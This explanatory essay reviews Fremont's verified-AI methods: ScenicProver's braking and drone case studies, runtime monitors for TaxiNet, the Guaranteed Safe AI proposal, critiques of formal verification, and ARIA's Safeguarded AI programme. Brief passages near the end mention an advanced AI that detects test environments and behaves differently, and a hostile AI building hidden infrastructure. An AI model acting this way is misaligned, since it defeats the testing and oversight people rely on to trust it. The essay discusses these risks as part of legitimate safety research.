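The sensor contracts, which represent manufacturers' specifications, guarantee an error of at most 0.1 m. The radar's contract assumes that the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's assumes suitable weather. When both assumptions hold, at least two readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance. The median is therefore also within 0.1 m, because it either is one of those two readings or lies between them. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, so about 35% of cases needed no testing.

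Their appendix lists the evidence after eight hours of simulation:

| Part of the car | Evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and laser, within their specifications | Assumed | 100% |
| Median filter | Lean proof | 100% |
| Perception system, all conditions | 5,322 passes and 197 failures, counting cases covered by the proof as passes | 95.59% |
| Speedometer | Assumed | 100% |
| Software that orders full braking when the car is too close | Lean proof | 100% |
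| Brakes | Assumed | 99% |

The bound for the whole car is therefore 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Another Lean proof connects the component contracts to the 5 m requirement. It assumes, among other things, that the car starts from rest and far enough away, and that neither car exceeds set limits on speed, acceleration and braking.

For comparison, the team ran the analysis without the sensor specifications, testing the perception system in all conditions for eight hours. The system passed 3,374 tests and failed 220, which gave bounds of 92.55% for perception and 91.55% for the car. Vin and colleagues report that the method with specifications achieved a better bound in 15 minutes.

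The two analyses differ only in how they treat perception. The baseline uses the same assumptions about the brakes and speedometer and the same proof about the braking software, although Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the system "as a monolith". Neither analysis directly tests whether the car stays 5 m back. A direct test might have given a much higher bound, since an inaccurate reading does not always bring the car too close. If the car had stayed 5 m back in all 3,594 baseline runs, for instance, the bound would have been 99.8%.

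The larger number of cases also accounts for only about half a point of the three-point gain. The perception bound is 1.33 percentage points below the observed pass rate in the baseline and 0.84 points below it in the improved analysis. The rest of the gain comes from the higher pass rate, which is 96.43% compared with 93.88% in the baseline.

This difference is puzzling because both figures estimate how often the same perception system is accurate in the same scenario, and chance alone would rarely separate them by more than a percentage point. One possible explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes violated its specification in the cases the improved analysis did not simulate. If so, 94.59% could be too high even for the simulated car. Or the two sets of runs may have differed in some way the appendix does not record.

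### The drone study and AI-written proofs

In the second case study, an inspection drone must stay more than 1 m from a wall and the floor. One of its positioning systems uses satellites and is assumed to be accurate to within 0.3 m when reception is good. The other uses a camera and motion sensors and is assumed to be equally accurate in winds up to 6 m/s. A Lean proof covers flights with good reception and moderate wind.

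Testing the whole drone for eight hours produced 1,752 passes and no failures, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the pass rate at 99.9% confidence. With the proof, ScenicProver counted 3,718 passes in the same time, though it simulated only 1,738 of them, and the bound rose to 99.81%. Here the improvement does come from the larger number of cases, and it roughly halves the largest failure rate consistent with the evidence, from 0.39% to 0.19%. But the higher bound depends on assumptions about the sensors and about how the drone responds to commands, which the whole-drone test does not need.

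The researchers wrote the braking proofs by hand, which "took significant time". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, although Vin and colleagues consider the two studies similar in complexity. Some of the braking proofs were hard to automate with older methods because they involve a kind of arithmetic in which no algorithm can prove or disprove every statement.

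Users do not have to trust the AI system that writes the proofs. ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contract, so the AI cannot substitute an easier one, and Lean rejects any invalid proof. But Lean cannot check whether the contract captures the right requirement or whether an assumed sensor specification is true. As proofs become easier to write, more of the risk will lie in the contracts and assumptions.

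### How far the guarantees reach

Despite the paper's focus on learning-enabled systems, neither case study appears to have run a trained network. The simulated sensors add errors from a simple model to the true value. In the braking study, for example, the "camera" outputs the true distance plus a little Gaussian noise. A real network can fail systematically, as TaxiNet did when the aircraft's shadow entered the image.

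The mathematics would still apply to a trained network, because the testing procedure treats a component as a black box. But the studies do not show how strong a bound ScenicProver would achieve for such a network, or whether engineers could find useful contracts for it. Vin and colleagues call both studies somewhat simplified, and plan to add methods for analysing neural networks and to study a larger industrial system.

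The guarantees also apply only to the simulated system, and a footnote leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work. That gap was large when Fremont and co-authors measured it on the test track in 2020. Like TaxiNet's pass rate, the percentages depend on the mix of conditions in the Scenic program.

The combination rule requires every bound, including assumed ones, to refer to the same distribution of runs. A manufacturer might show that brakes work 99% of the time on a dry test track, but that would not justify a 99% bound in a scenario with rain and snow. ScenicProver labels such evidence "Assumed" in its output, so a reviewer can at least find it and ask for better support.

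### Monitors and fallbacks

A contract guarantees nothing when its assumption fails, so a vehicle needs a way to detect this. In 2021, Fremont and colleagues proposed that self-driving cars carry a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the car is still within its operational design domain. If the car is about to leave that domain, the monitor triggers a fallback. The car might perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, abandoning its journey to keep people safe, or hand over to a human. A fallback can break minor rules to satisfy critical ones, for example by stopping in a no-parking zone.

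Fremont and colleagues point to an existing design called Simplex. Its decision module normally uses a high-performance controller, but switches to a simpler, verified one when the system is in danger of violating the safety requirement. Deciding when to switch is the hard part, because engineers seldom know exactly which conditions make a neural network unreliable.

In their 2021 tutorial, Seshia and colleagues learn the switching rule from simulations, this time for a system that does contain a trained network, TaxiNet. They ran 500 simulations and labelled each moment by whether the aircraft mostly stayed near the centreline shortly afterwards. They then trained a decision tree to predict the label from conditions such as the weather and time of day. They penalised missed dangers more heavily than false alarms, although they warn that people tend to ignore a monitor that raises too many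 false alarms.

The resulting monitor mostly raised alerts on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow causes the network to make errors. But the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near where black skid marks covered the centreline. The team had dropped tyre marks from its 2020 tests because their effect seemed negligible. Once it added skid marks to the monitor's inputs, the monitor switched to the safe controller after ten time steps on a marked stretch and switched back afterwards.

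Seshia and colleagues illustrate the improvement with example runs but do not give an overall failure rate. The "safe" controller was a simple stand-in for a human pilot, and a real aircraft would need a reliable way to detect skid marks without depending on the same network. The tutorial also says that learned monitors lack the "hard guarantees" of many monitors built from specifications.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead derive a monitor for TaxiNet by proof. They leave the network out of the analysis and allow its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. They divide the aircraft's position and heading into three ranges each, and model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states. Software then computes which sequences of estimates could take the aircraft more than 8 m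 from the centreline or turn it more than 35 degrees. Ruling out only those sequences gives the "weakest assumption", the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees safety.

The condition allows some incorrect estimates. For example, when the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are safe. Only one is correct, but all three make the controller turn left. At run time, a monitor checks the network's estimates against the assumption and aborts when they violate it.

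This guarantee is much stronger than a ScenicProver bound because it is not probabilistic and holds for any network, camera or lighting. But it applies to a coarse model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 position ranges, the model had 92,709 states and the analysis took 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues warn that larger models may become unmanageable.

Using error rates from 11,108 images, the team also found that the probability of the monitor aborting approaches 1 as a run gets longer, although it rises more slowly for a more accurate network. The model doesn't cover what happens after an abort, so a real aircraft would still need a safe way to stop.

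Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contract-based methods state what a network must do to keep the system safe but cannot quantify safety when the network does not do it. They propose a probabilistic framework partly for this reason. ScenicProver partly addresses this objection by estimating how often a contract holds. However, its rule for combining components still treats every run with a violated contract as a possible failure of the whole system, including runs in which a wrong distance reading would have done no harm.

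## How does his work relate to the verified AI programme and the wider AI safety debate?

Scenic and VerifAI put into practice a research programme that Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry set out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They published the first version in July 2016, in response to a call for papers from a Carnegie Mellon workshop on safety and control for AI. They use "verified AI" to mean AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematically specified requirements. Fremont, Seshia's doctoral student, was not an author, but he has since worked on parts of all five challenges the paper identifies.

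| Challenge | What Fremont and co-authors contribute | What they mostly leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling an uncertain environment | Scenic | Learning how human drivers behave; working out automatically which assumptions a system depends on |
| Specifying what the system must do | Requirements on the whole vehicle, scored by robustness | Inferring specifications from data or demonstrations |
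| Modelling components that learn | Semantic features | Simplified mathematical models of neural networks; explanations of their outputs |
| Building engines for training, testing and verification | Scenic's sampler, VerifAI's searches, ScenicProver | Solvers that prove properties of neural networks |
| Designing systems that are correct from the start | Algorithmic improvisation, for planners and controllers | Training networks that provably meet a specification |

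The biggest gap is in modelling the learned components. To prove something about a neural network, engineers need a description of it simple enough to analyse. Fremont and co-authors mostly run the real network in a simulator instead, which works for a network of any size but proves nothing about untried inputs. In the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues left reasoning about the network's internals to future work.

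Scenic follows the programme closely in how it models environments. Verification tools traditionally use an "over-approximate" model, which allows every behaviour that might occur and some that cannot. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry thought this would fail in traffic, because if other drivers may do anything, some accident is always possible and the tool reports too many spurious bugs to be useful. Scenic avoids this by making some behaviours more likely than others. By 2022 the three were recommending that engineers use probabilities where they can estimate them reliably and sets of possible behaviours elsewhere.

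Fremont's strongest guarantees come from the dissertation's work on the last challenge, correct design. Fremont defines an "improviser" as a randomised algorithm that satisfies a hard constraint, a soft constraint and a randomness constraint. The hard and soft constraints work much as they do in Scenic. For a patrolling drone, the hard constraint might be to visit every location without a collision, and the soft constraint might be to usually keep its route close to the shortest one. The randomness constraint keeps the choice of route close to uniform, so that an intruder cannot predict it. Fremont gives efficient algorithms for constructing improvisers for some classes of problem, including versions that work whatever an adversary does, and proves that the task is computationally hard for others.

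These proofs need a compact formal description of the task, such as a grid of locations, and do not cover a camera or a neural network. The dissertation turns to testing because it requires only a simulator and can therefore be used on systems "currently well out of reach of formal verification", including self-driving cars.

### Links to AI safety research

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival, sat on Fremont's doctoral committee. Fremont's TaxiNet paper and dissertation both cite the 2015 research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI that Russell wrote with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, alongside the verified AI paper. The TaxiNet paper cites the two works in its first sentence, to support the claim that rigorous design methods are urgently needed as machine learning spreads through safety-critical applications.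 The dissertation cites them on the difficulty that machine learning poses for formal methods.

Both citations are about engineering reliable systems, and a committee member does not necessarily share a student's views on anything else. Fremont is not known to have made or signed any public statement on extinction risk, an AI pause or AI regulation, and his position cannot be inferred from the technical papers.

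Seshia, Russell and Tegmark, but not Fremont, are among the 17 co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that extends the verification approach to AI in general, including systems more intelligent than humans. The paper lists the verified AI programme as a central example of its approach. It also draws a parallel with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

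### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system, in this sense, needs a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. These correspond roughly to the environment E, the requirement Φ and the proof or testing procedure in Fremont's work. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide, which allows a fairly precise comparison with Fremont's methods.

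The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work by Fremont and others on aircraft and self-driving cars as examples of models that engineers build by hand, an approach they say would reach Level 4 or 5. That rating seems too high. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws, and Level 5 requires a specification that holds in every possible world. A Scenic program that experts have read and checked is closer to Level 3, a probabilistic model that human specialists have fully audited. Even then, the simulator that turns the program into images and motion is a separate, unverified layer, and its predictions differed markedly from the real car's path on the test track.

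Fremont's specifications fit Level 3 of 7, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties, such as staying 2.5 m from a pedestrian. A Level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues adopt the verified AI advice to specify the whole system when a component's task is hard to define.

On the verifier scale, which goes up to 10, VerifAI's random sampling resembles Level 3, where a tool fills in a test template at random. Its active searches resemble Level 4, where the tool uses earlier results to choose new tests. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least Level 8. The later ScenicProver gets close to Level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure, but its bounds for whole systems hold only with a stated confidence. Its Lean proofs about individual components do reach Level 9. All these guarantees are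 relative to the world model.

The sharpest difference concerns what the world model must contain. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover every future effect relevant to safety, over-approximating where feasible. A Scenic program samples from a distribution, so a rare but dangerous behaviour may never come up. But Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had warned against over-approximation in traffic. The 2024 paper addresses this by modelling engineered parts precisely and representing each person by a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. The set must be wide enough to include what people really do and narrow enough that the car can still move safely, and it is not obvious that such a set exists for a busy street.

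For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Scenic as one way to build the world model, a ranked rulebook as the specification, and runtime monitors that hand control to a backup system with a smaller set of core safety rules. This is close to the design that Fremont and co-authors proposed in 2021.

### Which risks the tools address

Judging from the systems in the published papers, Fremont's methods mainly reduce the risk of accidents in bounded physical tasks, such as following a runway or braking behind another car. In such tasks, engineers can list the relevant conditions, simulate them and write the requirement as a short formula. The limits below are also inferences from the papers.

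The methods do little to prevent misuse, since a vehicle can satisfy its safety specification while its owner uses it to commit a crime. The improvisation work does consider adversaries, but they are outsiders trying to intercept or obstruct the robot.

The tests also do not address deception. They assume that a system will behave the same way in use as it does in testing. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an advanced AI might detect features unique to the test environment and act differently there. A network that estimates an aircraft's position has no evident reason to do this, but simulated images could make a test easy to recognise for a system that did.

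Open-ended agents present another problem because they have no clear equivalent of an operational design domain. An agent with internet access and broad instructions can affect things that nobody thought to put in the model.

### Can the approach extend to general-purpose AI?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the symbolic rules available for physics, chemistry and biology are far from complete. Even with complete rules, he says, data about initial conditions would not be accurate enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that the biological modelling some proposals require would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

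Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe in the model for n steps, then the AI should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The calculation is sound, but ε describes how well the model matches the world, which no proof can establish. Engineers would need observations like those from the test track, for a far larger range of situations.

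They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is too chaotic to predict, but it does not show that people could read and audit such a model, which they would need to do to trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model may be simpler than the AI acting in it, as the rules of chess are simpler than a strong player's strategy. But chess is a favourable example, because its rules are complete and known.

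Their broadest reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Scenic shares this advantage, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

#### Defining harm

Specifying harm may be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody has a robust formal definition of "harmful" advice from a chatbot. Engineers can use a measurable substitute, but an AI that optimises hard for it may satisfy it and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, and that AI could help people draft and criticise specifications.

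A commenter on Dickson's post illustrates the difficulty with an example from ordinary software. A programmer can prove that code never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but proving that the same code will never trigger an unknown bug in some old database server elsewhere on the internet would require a description of every way the code could harm other systems.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats harm as any event that either happens or does not, so its mathematics works for many definitions of harm, but someone still has to supply one. Its method learns a distribution over theories of the world from data and seeks a cautious upper bound on the probability of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also combines a probabilistic world model with a guardrail and a safety bound.

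#### Limits on computation

Other critics say the obstacles are mathematical. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study agents that couple a language model to a general-purpose computer. They show that no algorithm can predict in every case whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can make this prediction, but it may need an impractical amount of computation.

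Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 position paper, had already answered this type of objection under Dickson's post, arguing that designers do not have to verify arbitrary programs because they can build systems whose safety is easy to verify. ScenicProver does this on a small scale by proving properties of short, loop-free code. Omohundro's answer is weaker for the language-model agents already in use, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

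Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so certifying each agent separately is not enough. This does not undermine contracts like ScenicProver's, which combine parts by stating what each assumes about the others.

Omohundro's own goal is narrower than proving that a general AI always behaves well. He wants to protect infrastructure from AI attacks and to let untrusted AI systems submit designs with proofs that a trusted program can check. The ScenicProver team used the second idea when it had Claude Code write its drone proofs. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

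### The agenda in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a large test of these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. The programme has £59 million, according to its page on ARIA's website. Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has taken over.

The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on this to be less likely now and shifts the focus to making society more resilient.

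ARIA also cancelled its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to open-source tools for AI agents that write and check proofs.

ARIA's move away from physical systems is the change most relevant to work like Fremont's. It dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the first priority. Existing projects continue, including one that is modelling pharmaceutical supply chains after interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. ARIA gave urgency as the main reason for the change, and Dalrymple added that results come faster in information technology. The decision removes one chance to test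 verification on physical systems, but given these reasons, it is not evidence that verification fails there. Ammann still lists car controllers, aircraft flight dynamics and robots among possible later applications.

An earlier cybersecurity programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, is an encouraging precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The method scaled poorly because the proofs took so much labour, a problem ARIA hopes AI will solve. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety itself. Ammann says the benefit will depend partly on how aligned and reliable the AI agents are, and leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
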